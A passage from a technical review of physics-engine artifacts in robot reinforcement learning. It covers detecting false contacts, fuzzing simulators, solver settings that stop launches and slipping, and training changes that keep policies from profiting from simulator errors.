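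SimuGuard first checks for an object that touched something in the last 40 ms, is moving faster than 0.5 m/s, and changed its velocity by at least 0.35 m/s in one step, an acceleration about nine times that of gravity. To be flagged, the object must then travel at least 4 cm within 240 ms and either fly freely for 16 ms or keep colliding violently with its container.

Next, SimuGuard discards motion that has an ordinary explanation. An object that has dropped 20 cm should be moving at about 2 m/s, so SimuGuard keeps the event only if the object exceeds 1.5 times that speed. If the robot shoves a basket with bread inside, SimuGuard keeps the event only if the bread moves at least 1.5 times as fast as the basket. These rules are cruder than an energy audit, but they need only positions, velocities and contacts.

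SimuGuard reproduces a flagged episode by rebuilding the scene from its random seed and repeating the recorded motor commands from the first step. Starting partway through from a saved state does not work in PhysX, because the engine cannot fully restore its data on earlier contacts, and the objects drift by millimetres to centimetres. A replay from the first step matches every recorded number, as one check found for all 96 failed episodes.

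SimuGuard can then change one setting 0.1 seconds before the artifact. The two runs are identical until that moment, so they have little time to drift apart before the artifact occurs. This makes it possible to compare single episodes.

PhysX threw the can because it had wrongly detected a 27.5 mm overlap between a piece of the can and a piece of the basket wall, which were actually 21 mm apart. When Zhou and colleagues replayed the same commands but made PhysX remove this overlap over several steps instead of one, the can stayed in the basket and the episode counted as a success.

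The error comes from the routine that finds the closest points of two shapes by building triangles between them. To avoid dividing by almost zero, PhysX 5.3.1 ignores a triangle if the square of twice its area, with lengths in metres, is at most 2⁻²³. This threshold is the gap between 1 and the next 32-bit floating-point number. PhysX does not scale it to the size of the objects, so it discards any triangle smaller than about 1.7 cm², including many that are usable. With thin basket walls, the search can stop early and return the wrong points. The engine may then measure to the far side of the wall and report the gap plus the wall's thickness as an overlap.

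PhysX 5.4.0 uses a threshold of 2⁻⁴⁶ instead. Zhou and colleagues ran the routine outside the simulator on the recorded positions. With the old threshold, it reproduced all 20 false contacts they had traced. The new threshold removed those and kept four genuine contacts.

They also ran a stress test to see what each engine does once objects overlap. They placed the can at 300 positions in the basket, nearly all with a real overlap of at least 5 mm, and gave PhysX and MuJoCo the same shapes and masses. They counted the can as thrown if it reached 1 m/s and moved at least 4 cm.

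| Engine and setting | Cans thrown | Median exit speed |
|---|---|---|
| PhysX, RoboTwin settings | 91% | 8.8 m/s |
| PhysX, can ten times heavier | 90% | 6.9 m/s |
| PhysX, more solver iterations | 90% | 16.8 m/s |
| PhysX, separation speed capped at 1 m/s | 65% | 1.4 m/s |
| PhysX, separation speed capped at 0.1 m/s | 0% | 0.14 m/s |
| MuJoCo, default contact (20 ms) | 5% | 0.56 m/s |
| MuJoCo, faster contact (8 ms) | 42% | 2.0 m/s |

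MuJoCo's advantage depends on its gentle default. With a shorter time constant for its contact spring, it threw the can in 42% of positions.

LingBot-VA succeeded in 83.1% of 260 episodes on five tasks with thin-walled containers. Of these episodes, 59 were flagged for an artifact (40 failures and 19 successes). Depending on how those 59 would have ended without artifacts, the success rate could be anywhere from 75.8% to 98.5%. Zhou and colleagues replayed them with the thrown object's separation speed capped for 0.3 seconds around the artifact. In the replays, 21 of the failures became successes and 10 of the successes became failures, which raised the overall rate to 87.3%. The same cap changed no outcome in 133 episodes without an artifact.

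They then corrected the threshold in the engine and ran the policies again. LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 episodes, up from 89, and a second policy, HyVLA, succeeded in 94, up from 90. The correction reversed the ranking of the two policies, though such small differences could be due to chance.

The artifacts mostly hurt these policies. Removing them raised the overall success rate in the replays, whereas removing an exploited artifact would lower it. The 10 successes that became failures did depend on an artifact, but probably by luck. For example, a can thrown out of the basket sometimes fell back in. SimuGuard tested finished policies and did not examine whether training had taught them to trigger false contacts. To look for exploitation, a designer could apply the same replays to a policy's highest-scoring episodes. If most of those episodes lost their high scores, and fresh rollouts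 in the corrected engine also scored lower, the return would depend on the artifact.

**Accuracy of the flags.** Five robotics engineers judged the motion implausible in 37 of 40 clips that SimuGuard flagged in the can task, and in none of 20 difficult clips without an artifact. The flags were much less reliable on the RoboLab and RoboDojo benchmarks, where only 26% and 30% of flagged episodes contained a real artifact. SimuGuard missed few artifacts. A reviewer checked 200 unflagged episodes and found one, in which an object stuck to an open gripper without a sudden jump in speed. The tool can therefore narrow down which episodes a person should watch, but its raw count doesn't measure how often artifacts occur.

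### Testing the engine without a policy

A designer can also search for errors in the physics engine before training a policy. PhyFu does this by fuzzing, which means feeding a program many automatically generated inputs to make it fail. A physics engine rarely crashes when it calculates something wrong, so Xiao and colleagues needed a rule for recognising wrong results.

One rule is that in a system without friction or chaos, two different starting states cannot lead to the same final state under the same forces. Friction would break this rule, because blocks that start in different places can slide to a stop at the same point.

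PhyFu tests an engine by running a simulation, slightly changing its starting state, and then adjusting the changed state to try to make both runs end in the same state. It makes these adjustments using the engine's own gradients, which describe how the final state depends on the starting state. The gradients are wrong if the adjustments never make the final states match, and the simulation itself is wrong if the final states match but the starting states are clearly different.

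Xiao and colleagues tested four engines, Brax, Warp, Taichi and Nimble, on two scenes each. One scene was always a group of bouncing balls, and the other was specific to the engine, such as a robot arm. Of 80,000 inputs, 5,932 (7.4%) produced an error. The researchers classed 341 of these as possible false alarms because they showed no obvious fault.

These numbers count inputs, not bugs, since a single bug can affect thousands of inputs. Many errors were in the gradients, which most reinforcement learning algorithms don't use, so errors in the simulated motion matter more here. About 1,100 inputs produced wrong positions and about 1,200 produced wrong velocities, and some produced both.

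With help from the developers, Xiao and colleagues traced seven bugs. Nimble applied each contact impulse twice when several objects collided at once, so velocities changed twice as much as they should. A policy could trigger this error by causing such a collision. Brax checked for contact only at the end of each timestep, and one user had already complained that this led to poor training results.

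PhyFu's rule excludes friction, so it cannot check the contacts that matter most in walking and grasping. PhyFu also generates inputs without regard to reward, so it finds errors that no policy would reach or benefit from.

### Learning agents as game testers

Game studios want agents to find exploits so that developers can remove the exploits before players find them. In *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues (2021) built a test level for the game company Electronic Arts in which one wall had no collision shape. A scripted agent following a map of the intended routes walked around the wall, while an agent rewarded for approaching its goal learned to walk through it.

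In a larger study, Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents*, rewarded agents only for reaching unfamiliar places. The map was 500 metres wide, 500 metres long and 50 metres high. The reward for a position was

R = 0.5 · (1 − N/500)

where N is the number of earlier visits to points within about 5 metres. A new place therefore earned about 0.5, and the reward fell to zero after 500 visits. The researchers trained 320 agents in parallel, in episodes of one minute, and usually started them in places that few agents had visited. The agents covered 90% of the map in around 24 hours, while agents that moved at random reached only the easy areas.

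To find bugs in this data, Gordillo and colleagues drew a boundary around the intended play area and saved the paths that crossed it. One path led through a wall segment whose collision shape they had removed on purpose. Another revealed an unplanned physics error in which agents got stuck between two objects and the engine eventually threw them into the sky. The researchers fixed this by closing the gap. Agents would earn reward for being thrown into an unfamiliar part of the sky, so they had an incentive to return to the gap, but the researchers do not report whether agents learned to do so.

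This method finds only errors that take the character somewhere new. It would miss an agent that gained speed from every footstep but stayed within the map's boundary. For robots, a designer could instead reward an agent for the created energy measured in the audit. Training would then search directly for motions that gain energy from the engine, before anyone trains a policy for the real task.

According to *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), Electronic Arts has since used reinforcement learning to handle difficult navigation when testing Battlefield 2042 and Dead Space, but kept scripted bots for other behaviour.

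Language models can now do some of this work without any training on the game. *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (Maniar and Banatt, 2026) describes Buddy, an agent built at Riot Games that completes the main quest of an unpublished role-playing game. It plays for more than 45 minutes, at a median cost of $0.69 per run with a small model. When something goes wrong, Buddy reports what it expected and what it observed. It acts through commands such as "talk to this character", so it is better suited to finding broken quests than faults in contact physics. Another agent turns each successful run into a fixed script, which developers can run on later versions without paying for a language model. A robotics team could similarly save the starting state and motor commands of a known exploit and replay them after every change to the engine.

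## Which changes to the engine remove the artifacts, and at what cost?

Shorter timesteps and a gentler way of separating overlapping bodies remove much of the energy that a policy could gain from the engine, often without doubling the solver time. Guaranteeing that bodies never overlap typically takes 100 to 1,000 times the run time of an ordinary engine. Most of these measurements come from scenes without a learned policy, so they show how much a change reduces an error but not how much return a policy would lose.

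### Fixed timesteps

Robot training normally uses a fixed timestep, but a game must handle a varying frame rate. According to the PhysX documentation, very long, very short or strongly varying steps are likely to make motion jittery. NVIDIA's *Simulation Management* describes the usual solution, in which physics advances in equal steps, by default 60 per simulated second, and the engine runs as many as each frame needs.

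Unreal Engine limits how many physics substeps it runs per frame. In an example from Epic Games' *Physics sub stepping in Unreal Engine*, the engine splits a 50 ms frame into two 25 ms substeps. It divides a very slow frame evenly into the maximum number of substeps, so each one can be longer than 25 ms. An agent trained this way could in principle benefit from slowing the computer down, for example by making hundreds of objects collide, because the physics would then become coarser. Cheney's soft robots lengthened their own timestep in a similar way. A second setting, which caps the physics time per frame, limits the effect. A fixed timestep avoids the problem in training, and it has no drawback there because training doesn't need to run in real time.

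### Why many short steps beat one long step

A designer can use extra computing time to run more solver passes in each step or to take more, shorter steps. *Small Steps in Physics Simulation* (Macklin, Storey and colleagues, 2019) found that n short substeps with one solver pass each are much more accurate than one long step with n passes.

Suppose a 1 kg link hangs from the ceiling and a 1,000 kg weight hangs from the link. The solver corrects the lower joint first and then the upper one. To close a gap in the lower joint, it moves the two bodies in inverse proportion to their masses, so the weight rises by only a thousandth of the gap. Correcting the upper joint then pulls the link back up to the ceiling and reopens most of the gap. Each pass therefore removes only about 0.1% of the weight's error.

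Meanwhile, gravity lowers the weight by g · h² in every step before the solver starts. The stretch stops growing when the solver's correction equals this drop, which happens at roughly

stretch = g · h² / (n · r)

where n is the number of passes, r is the share of the error that one pass removes, and n · r is small. With a step of one sixtieth of a second and 100 passes, the weight hangs just over 2.5 cm too low. With 100 substeps of one pass each, it hangs 0.27 mm too low. Each substep has 100 times fewer passes, but gravity has 10,000 times less effect on the position, so the error is about 100 times smaller.

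Macklin and colleagues measured the same ratio in an extreme test, a chain about 20 cm long carrying a weight, with a mass ratio of 1 to 100,000. The largest error was 322.1 metres with 100 passes and 3.2 metres with 100 substeps. A chain of rigid bodies with a ratio of 1 to 1,000 gave more useful results:

| Setting | Time per frame | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step, 100 passes | 4 ms | Joints visibly separate |
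| 1 step, 500 passes | 17 ms | Chain still visibly stretches |
| 100 substeps, 1 pass each | 6 ms | Chain is stiff and stable |

The substeps add only 2 ms because the engine detects collisions once per frame and reuses the contacts. In *Solver2D*, a 2024 post on the Box2D game engine's website, Erin Catto explains how an engine can keep those contacts up to date. The engine stores each contact as two points, one fixed to each body, and recalculates the gap between them in every substep. This approximation can miss a contact if a body changes course within the frame, so Macklin and colleagues also create contacts between surfaces that are close but not yet touching.

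Substepping reduces the error in velocity only in proportion to the step size h, so damping forces benefit less than positions do. Shorter steps also remove much of the unintended damping that an implicit integrator adds, so a robot that held still because of that damping may start to shake. The designer then has to add the real machine's damping to the model.

Very short steps can also produce movements too small for 32-bit floating-point numbers to represent. With 100 substeps per sixtieth of a second, gravity should move a body at rest by 0.27 micrometres in its first substep. At a height of 10 metres, neighbouring 32-bit values are almost 1 micrometre apart, so the new position rounds back to the old one. If the engine calculates velocity from the change in position, the velocity stays at zero and the body never falls.

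Isaac Lab can run substeps with the Newton engine through the num_substeps setting. According to Isaac Lab's *Solver Transitioning*, the framework then doesn't have to process data between substeps. This saves time, but a designer who logs contacts through Isaac Lab may miss what happens in between.

PhysX lets the designer choose the number of solver passes for each body, with defaults of 4 for position and 1 for velocity. It solves each group of touching or jointed bodies together, using the highest count set for any body in the group. A robot can therefore change how accurately its own motion is simulated by touching an object with a higher count. The PhysX documentation recommends giving every body the same count to avoid this variation where it is unwanted.

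### Implicit integration

An implicit integrator estimates how forces will change during a step and takes this into account. MuJoCo recommends one called implicitfast for most models, because it is more stable than the engine's Euler method and needs a similar amount of computation. For bodies that spin freely in empty space, it adds a calculation that conserves rotational energy exactly and takes at most about 1% more time.

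MuJoCo's implicitfast integrator doesn't correct every integration error. The documentation includes a complicated pendulum that quickly diverges with both Euler and implicitfast but conserves energy well with Runge-Kutta. With the integrator called implicit, the same pendulum loses energy instead. A designer who switches to it would stop the divergence but could introduce the false damping that helps a policy hold an arm still. None of MuJoCo's implicit methods includes contact forces when estimating how forces change over a time step, so changing the integrator does little to stop a foot from bouncing out of the floor.

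### Limiting the separation speed

Shorter steps make launches worse in an engine that clears the whole overlap at once. With 100 substeps per sixtieth of a second, a 20 mm overlap would push the bodies apart at 120 m/s. Macklin and colleagues prevent this by changing the contact condition to

gap + max(d − v(max) · h, 0) ≥ 0

where the gap is negative when the bodies overlap, d is the overlap at the start of the substep, and v(max) is the highest separation speed the designer allows. The solver has to remove only v(max) · h of the overlap in each substep and may leave the rest for later.

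An engine can limit the speed at which it pushes overlapping bodies apart. A body rises about 5 cm after separating if the limit is 1 m/s, and only half a millimetre if it is 0.1 m/s. The limit takes almost no computing time, but at 0.1 m/s the engine needs 0.2 seconds to clear a 20 mm overlap. A hand may hold an object by overlapping it during that time, which is ten control steps of 20 ms. Zhou and colleagues found that keeping such a limit on throughout lowered the success rate on one task. A designer therefore has to check both the exit speed and how long the overlap lasts.

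### Removing the velocity that the correction adds

Catto built Solver2D to compare eight solvers in one simplified engine. Most handle one constraint at a time. All ran at 60 steps per second with 4 main passes or substeps, and solvers with a second stage used 2 passes for it. The last column counts each solver's passes through all the constraints in a step, including preparation. These passes take up most of the computing time.

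| Solver | Main method | How it removes overlap | Constraint loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGS | 4 passes | Adds separation speed (Baumgarte) | 6 |
| PGS_NGS | 4 passes | Moves bodies in a separate position stage | 8 |
| PGS_NGS_Block | 4 passes, two contacts solved together | Separate position stage | 8 |
| PGS_Soft | 4 passes | Damped spring, then relaxation | 8 |
| TGS_Sticky | 4 substeps | Baumgarte, then relaxation | 8 |
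| TGS_Soft | 4 substeps | Damped spring, then relaxation | 10 |
| TGS_NGS | 4 substeps | Separate position stage | 10 |
| XPBD | 4 substeps | Moves bodies, then derives velocities | 10 |

Relaxation removes the extra speed that the engine added to separate the bodies. The engine first solves the contacts with this speed included and moves the bodies. It then solves the contacts again without it and keeps the new velocities, but doesn't move the bodies again.

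Suppose a body is 20 mm inside the floor in a simulation with a timestep of 4 ms and a Baumgarte factor of 0.2. The first solve gives the body an upward speed of 1 m/s, which lifts it by 4 mm. The second solve, called relaxation, has a target speed of zero, so it reduces the floor's push until the body stops. The next step lifts the body by another 3.2 mm and stops it again. Without relaxation, only gravity would have slowed the body, and it would have left the floor at about 0.8 m/s.

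Relaxation doesn't make the floor sticky, because the solver can't reduce the floor's total push below zero. If a robot jumps with its own motors and the floor hasn't added any speed, relaxation doesn't slow the robot down.

The separate position stage, called NGS, instead avoids the problem by moving the bodies apart with temporary velocities that are never added to their real velocities. Each pass removes a fixed share of the overlap regardless of the timestep, so shorter steps remove overlaps faster in simulated time.

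Neither method removes all the energy. Lifting a body 20 mm adds about 0.2 joules per kilogram, even if the body ends up at rest. This is much less than the 12.5 joules per kilogram from clearing the overlap in a single 4 ms step, but the robot could still gain height or be pushed sideways. A reward function that calculates speed from the change in position still rewards the robot for being pushed forward, even after relaxation has removed the velocity. The PhysX documentation similarly warns that a constrained body's reported velocity may not match its change in position.

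Catto says relaxation takes a lot of computation but dramatically improves the simulation. In the table, PGS_Soft needs a third more constraint loops than PGS. The comparison doesn't give the solvers equal computing time, and Catto suggests giving PGS 8 passes instead of 4 to compensate. The results are mostly videos of difficult scenes, with no measured errors, and Catto tuned each solver to do well on average.

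TGS_Sticky stacked objects stably without reusing forces from the previous step, but the objects could oscillate sideways. XPBD handled friction poorly, possibly because of a mistake in Catto's implementation. Catto planned to use TGS_Soft, which combines substeps, springs, relaxation and warm starting, in version 3 of Box2D.

A later test suggests that even a modern engine can fail under load. Godot Rapier's *v0.35* reports that in Box2D 3.1 a pyramid collapsed and a grid of joints flew infinitely far apart. Box2D took 4.9 ms on the grid and the Rapier engine took 10.2 ms, but the times aren't comparable because only Rapier kept the grid intact. The test comes from the developers of the Rapier add-on for the Godot game engine, and the add-on that connects Box2D to Godot could also have caused the failures.

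### Soft contacts

A soft contact replaces the abrupt correction with a damped spring. A stiffer spring keeps bodies from sinking but throws out an overlapping body faster. With a natural frequency f, and ω = 2πf, a body resting on a single contact sinks by

depth = g / ω²

With a 5 Hz spring, the body comes to rest 10 mm deep in the floor. If it starts 20 mm deep, it rises only to that resting depth and never leaves the floor. With a 30 Hz spring, the body rests only 0.3 mm deep, but if it starts 20 mm deep, it leaves the floor at about 1.3 m/s. These figures assume a very short timestep and critical damping, which is the least damping that prevents oscillation.

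Catto recommends keeping the spring's frequency below half the number of steps per second, or 30 Hz at 60 steps per second. Four substeps per step raise this limit to 120 Hz, at which the body sinks less than 0.02 mm. The stiffer spring would launch overlapping bodies faster, so TGS_Soft also needs relaxation.

MuJoCo lets the designer set the spring's time constant, its damping ratio, and its impedance d, a number between 0 and 1 that determines how strongly the contact can push. If the impedance is constant, the resting depth is

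r = a · (1 − d) · timeconst² · dampratio²

where a is the acceleration the object would have without the contact. With a time constant of 20 ms, a damping ratio of 1 and an impedance of 0.95, an object resting under its own weight sinks 0.2 mm. But if a force of 10 newtons presses a 10-gram object against a wall, a is 1,000 m/s² and the object sinks 2 cm. A contact that looks firm when a cup stands on a table can therefore be far too soft when a strong hand squeezes the cup. Raising the impedance to 0.99 would reduce the depth to 4 mm.

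PhysX has had a similar option since version 5.1. NVIDIA's *Rigid Body Dynamics* says it works best when the number and positions of the contact points change little between frames, which may not happen with complex meshes. Designers can't copy a time constant directly from MuJoCo, because PhysX defines it as the length of a full oscillation. A value of 20 ms gives a spring about 40 times stiffer in PhysX than in MuJoCo. Newton uses stiffness and damping values instead and converts them for its MuJoCo solver. Newton's *MuJoCo Integration* says the solver uses MuJoCo's defaults if either value is zero or negative, so a designer who sets damping to zero to get a bouncy contact will get a critically damped one.

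### When soft contacts slip

Soft contacts can also let objects slide when friction should hold them. Ferguson, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Intersection-free Rigid Body Dynamics*, placed a block on a slope where a friction coefficient of 0.5 should be just enough to hold it. The block stayed in place at 0.5 in Chrono and 0.505 in Bullet, but it took 0.7 in Houdini's own solver and 0.9 in MuJoCo. Raising the coefficient to 0.9 would stop the sliding in this scene, but could give the robot much more grip than it should have in others.

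MuJoCo's documentation recommends changing the solver settings instead. The designer can use a round friction cone rather than a pyramid, raise a setting called impratio, which makes friction stiffer relative to the normal force, and run the Newton method (a solver unrelated to the Newton engine) with a very small tolerance. If the object still slips, an extra stage called Noslip can recalculate only the friction forces, ignoring the softness of the contact. The documentation calls this an ad hoc mechanism and reports instabilities in some models where several contacts interact.

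In PhysX, the solver determines how often friction is applied. By default, the older PGS solver applies it only in the last three position passes and in the velocity passes. TGS, the substepping solver, applies it in every pass and is slightly slower, according to NVIDIA.

Heavy damping can make slipping look as if it has stopped. Suppose friction falls 0.1 newtons short of holding a 1 kg foot. Without damping, the foot slides 5 cm in the first second. With damping of 20 newtons per m/s, it creeps at about 5 mm per second, which a viewer will easily overlook. Over a 20-second episode, it still moves about 10 cm. The damping also slows legitimate movements, so the policy may learn to push harder than the real robot needs to.

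### Continuous collision detection

Engines use two main methods to stop fast bodies from passing through thin ones between steps. Storey's *PHYSX 4* lists both as features of PhysX. The sweep method stops a body at the first contact along its path. The speculative method adds a contact before the bodies touch and limits their approach speed to the gap divided by the timestep. If a foot is 2 mm above the floor and falling at 1 m/s, a 5 ms timestep limits its speed to 0.4 m/s, so it lands exactly on the surface.

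A speculative contact can slow a body that would have missed the other object. For example, a ball about to pass just beyond the edge of a table may bounce off an invisible extension of the tabletop. If this happens repeatedly, a policy could learn to brake or push against surfaces that aren't there.

Sweeping is off by default in PhysX, and the designer has to enable it both for the whole scene and for each fast body. Comments in NVIDIA's code, which Flax Engine includes, describe a faster version that makes simplifying assumptions about how bodies move. Fast bodies may still pass through one another with this version. The time that sweeping adds depends on how many fast bodies the scene contains, so a designer can limit it by sweeping only small parts such as fingertips.

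Continuous collision detection doesn't separate bodies that already overlap, stop soft contacts from sinking, or correct a false overlap from a faulty geometry routine. The designer has to repair or replace the faulty routine. Newton's use_mujoco_contacts option sets whether MuJoCo or Newton supplies the contacts. By switching it, a designer can check whether an artifact comes from collision detection while keeping the same solver.

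### Guaranteeing that bodies never overlap

Rigid IPC, the simulator that Ferguson and colleagues built, guarantees that bodies don't overlap at the end of a step or at any point along their paths. It places a repelling barrier around every surface, with an energy proportional to

b(d) = −(d − D)² · ln(d / D)

for distances d between 0 and a chosen range D, and zero beyond that. If D is 1 mm, surfaces 0.01 mm apart repel each other about 90 times as strongly as surfaces 0.5 mm apart. The energy becomes infinite at zero distance.

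A solver working in finite jumps could skip over the barrier, so whenever it proposes new positions, Rigid IPC checks the complete curved path of each body for collisions and shortens the jump if it finds one. Even with rounding errors, the check never misses a real collision, though it may report one that wouldn't happen.

Ferguson and colleagues report that Rigid IPC is two to three orders of magnitude slower than other engines. These are some of the average times, on up to 16 processor cores except for the last two scenes, which used up to 64:

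| Scene | Bodies | Time per 10 ms step |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting device held by friction | 7 | 0.02 s |
| Bolt turning in a nut | 2 | 3.5 s |
| Wrecking ball hitting 560 boxes | 575 | 4.8 s |
| Bicycle chain | 138 | 21.6 s |
| Objects packed into a 3D printer | 10 | 33.5 s |

Training a policy with 50 million actions, at two such steps per action, would take about 23 days at the speed of the lifting device simulation and 11 years at the speed of the bolt simulation, which takes 3.5 seconds per step. Testing a finished policy this way is more practical, because a 20-second episode takes just under two hours even at the slower speed.

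Ordinary engines may not match this guarantee against overlaps, even with much more careful settings. Bullet needed time steps of 0.1 ms to avoid overlaps in some simple scenes. In a simulation of one chain net, MuJoCo still produced overlaps after Ferguson and colleagues raised its iteration limit from 100 to 1,000, and after they changed its solver and integrator.

Rigid IPC guarantees that bodies never overlap, but it doesn't conserve energy and gives no direct control over how much they bounce. Every scene must also start without overlaps, so Rigid IPC could not run the 650 LIBERO starting states that place objects inside the floor or table. The 2021 version doesn't support jointed robots either.

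Midas, the simulator whose policies kept a cylinder clear of its container's walls, adds joints and motors. Chen and colleagues save computing time by describing each body with 12 numbers instead of 6, which lets it deform slightly. Its points then move in straight lines during the solve, and these are much faster to check for collisions than curved paths.

### Precision and invalid numbers

Switching from 32-bit to 64-bit physics removes nearly all rounding problems at the scale of a robot, but it doubles the memory for each number and is much slower on many graphics cards. A solution that uses fewer computing resources is to avoid adding small movements to large coordinates. Catto found that bodies far from the origin floated in XPBD, because it calculated velocity by subtracting two large positions. The corrected code keeps the change in position as a separate small number, calculates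 the velocity from it, and adds it to the full position only at the end of the step. Catto also stored contact points relative to each body, and then simulated a pile of jointed figures more than 30 km from the origin.

PhysX instead offers a floating origin through the function shiftOrigin(). According to its documentation, shifting the origin can take a lot of computation and is recommended only when distance causes precision problems. The designer also has to keep track of every shift. If the reward uses the robot's position without correcting for a 100-metre shift, the robot may appear to have travelled 100 metres in one step.

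Range checks take little time. MuJoCo checks positions and velocities before it calculates the forces, and it checks accelerations afterwards. It resets the simulation if it finds an invalid or very large value. The training code should detect this reset and end the episode, so that a falling robot doesn't continue from an upright pose.

A designer can add stricter limits based on the real machine. If a robot's hip turns at no more than 20 radians per second and its leg is half a metre long, the hip alone can't move the foot faster than 10 m/s relative to the body. After allowing for the other joints, the designer might end any episode in which the foot exceeds 25 m/s. A limit that is too low would also end episodes with legitimate kicks or falls, and the policy would learn to avoid those movements.

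If PhysX reaches its limit on contact memory, it drops contacts and joint constraints, and it reports this only in a special checked build. A policy that presses many objects together could therefore make some contacts disappear. To prevent this, the designer can check peak memory use after a test run and raise the limit. The only drawback is that the simulation uses more memory.

### Remedies and settings

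| Artifact | Remedy | Setting | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy from coarse steps, late contacts | Shorter fixed steps | MuJoCo: timestep; Isaac Lab: dt; Newton in Isaac Lab: num_substeps | Time rises with the number of steps |
| Instability from damping or fast spinning | Implicit integration | MuJoCo: integrator="implicitfast" | Similar to Euler |
| Stretched joints, inaccurate contact forces | Substeps or more solver passes | MuJoCo: iterations, tolerance; PhysX: setSolverIterationCounts; Newton in Isaac Lab: num_substeps | 6 ms for 100 substeps and 4 ms for 100 passes in the chain test |
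| Launches from overlap | Limit on separation speed | PhysX: setMaxDepenetrationVelocity; Isaac Lab: max_depenetration_velocity | Overlaps last longer |
| Launches from overlap | Soft contact | MuJoCo: solref, solimp; PhysX: negative restitution, setDamping; Newton: shape_material_ke, shape_material_kd | Bodies sink into each other |
| Slipping | Stiffer or more frequent friction | MuJoCo: cone, impratio, noslip_iterations; PhysX: eENABLE_FRICTION_EVERY_ITERATION; Newton in Isaac Lab: impratio | More solver time; Noslip can be unstable |
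| Bodies passing through thin objects | Sweeping or earlier contacts | PhysX: eENABLE_CCD; MuJoCo: margin; Newton: shape_margin | More collision checks; early contacts can block free space |
| Any overlap | Rigid IPC | Separate simulator | About 100 to 1,000 times slower |
| Rounding far from the origin | 64-bit numbers or a shifted origin | MuJoCo: 64-bit by default; PhysX: shiftOrigin() | Slower arithmetic on many graphics cards; each shift can be expensive |
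| Invalid or extreme values | Range checks that end the episode | MuJoCo: mj_checkPos, mj_checkVel, mj_checkAcc | Little time; strict limits also end legitimate motions |
| Dropped contacts | More contact memory | PhysX: maxNbContactDataBlocks | Memory |

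## Can training be changed so that exploiting artifacts does not pay?

Changes to training can remove the advantage of exploiting at least some artifacts. In the best-measured case, a simulated robot arm became far better at putting pegs into sockets once training gave less weight to episodes in which the peg had sunk into the socket's solid material. This approach suits designers who can't use a more accurate physics engine. They can also subtract a penalty from the reward, limit the robot's actions, end an episode early, or randomize the settings that an exploit depends on. All of these methods leave the error in the engine, so they stop an exploit only if it earns less reward than a policy that doesn't use it.

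### Discounting episodes with overlap

In *IndustReal*, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained a robot arm to assemble small parts in Isaac Gym. The pegs were 8 to 16 mm across and fit into holes with a clearance of 0.5 to 0.6 mm. The simulation ran at 120 physics steps per second, the highest practical rate on the team's hardware. Tang and colleagues consider some false overlap between parts unavoidable in such simulations and warn that a policy can exploit it to raise its reward.

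Their remedy, the simulation-aware policy update, first measures how deeply the peg and socket overlap. It picks 1,000 points on and inside the peg, places them at the peg's current position relative to the socket, and finds the nearest point on the socket's surface to each. If a point lies inside the socket's solid material, its distance to that surface is its depth. The largest depth in the episode is d.

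The filter leaves an episode out of the training update if d is more than 1 mm. The weighting multiplies the episode's return by

1 − tanh(d / ε)

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1, and ε sets how fast the weight falls. With ε = 1 mm, for example, an episode keeps 90% of its return at a depth of 0.1 mm, 54% at 0.5 mm and 24% at 1 mm. (The paper's text uses the largest depth, but its list of rewards gives the mean.)

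Tang and colleagues trained policies in four ways and tested each in 5,000 simulated trials. They counted successes under several rules, which ranged from accepting every insertion to accepting only those with less than 0.5 mm of overlap.

| Training | Success rate under the strictest and loosest rules |
|---|---|
| Overlap ignored | No more than 40% |
| Filter only | No more than 40% |
| Weighting only | No more than 40% |
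| Filter and weighting | 84.9% to 87.6% |

The first policy did surprisingly badly even under the loosest rule, which counted every success. It should have scored well there if sinking into the socket had been an easy way into the hole. Overlap may instead have caused training to reward the wrong behavior. The reward rises as the peg approaches its final position, so a policy could get some of it by pressing the peg into the material beside the hole. Tang and colleagues don't test this explanation or explain why the filter and the weighting work only in combination.

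Subtracting a fixed penalty of 5 points has little effect when success earns a bonus of 100, but multiplying the return by a weight of 0.24 removes 76% of any positive return. If the return is negative, however, weighting rewards deeper overlap, because a weight of 0.24 raises a return of −100 to −24. *IndustReal* avoids this by using the negative logarithm of an average distance as its insertion reward, which is positive as long as that distance is below 1 metre.

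The measurement covers only the peg and its socket, so a policy could still gain from fingers that sink into the peg. The hardest insertions involve the most contact, so the filter may also discard many of them and leave the policy with fewer examples to learn from.

### Results on the real arm and in later assembly work

On a real arm, the insertion policies succeeded in 100 of 120 attempts. They inserted 46 of 60 pegs, 37 of 40 gears, and 17 of 20 electrical connectors of a kind that never appeared in training. When the robot also had to find, pick up and carry the parts, it succeeded in 107 of 120 attempts. Most failures occurred because a part slipped in the gripper or wedged in its socket.

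Real parts can't overlap, so these policies had clearly learned insertions that work without overlap. But Tang and colleagues did not run the real arm with a policy trained without the simulation-aware update. Their system also used a new alignment reward, a training schedule of increasing difficulty, and a change to how the arm carries out commands, so the real-world success rate doesn't show how much the update contributed.

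*AutoMate* (2024) extended the approach to 100 different two-part assemblies. It kept a penalty for simulation error, but reinforcement learning alone was ineffective, so it added a reward for following a demonstrated path. Each path was made by taking the parts apart in simulation and reversing the motion. With this added reward, training produced effective policies for about 80% of the assemblies.

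Most of the original part models overlapped even when correctly assembled. A penalty on overlap would have punished the correct final position, and a 1 mm filter could have discarded every success. The researchers therefore moved the surfaces apart to leave a 0.5 mm gap on all sides.

*SPARR* (2026) reports that assembly policies trained in simulation typically succeed up to about 80% of the time on real robots. To correct the remaining errors, it trains a second policy on the real robot to adjust the first one's actions. This doesn't require anyone to identify the simulator's errors, but it requires practice on hardware. Such adjustments are also unlikely to fix a policy whose whole strategy depends on an artifact.

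### Rewarding contacts from a real demonstration

In *ConCent*, Kim, Saito and colleagues (2026) reward a robot for making the same contacts in the same order as in a real demonstration. They record one demonstration with a depth camera and replay its actions in MuJoCo, where a group of small spheres represents each object. They adjust the spheres until the simulated objects move more like the real ones. A final replay shows which spheres and robot parts touch at each stage.

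The main reward is largest when all of these pairs touch, and it depends on the pair that is furthest apart. If a contact error threw the block into the hole, this reward would fall because the gripper would no longer be touching the block, whereas a reward based only on the block's position would rise.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on a real robot that had to fit a 40 mm block into a 42 mm square hole. All four versions used the same policy to pick up and align the block and differed only in their training for the insertion.

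| Shapes in the simulator | Reward for the insertion | Successes in 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
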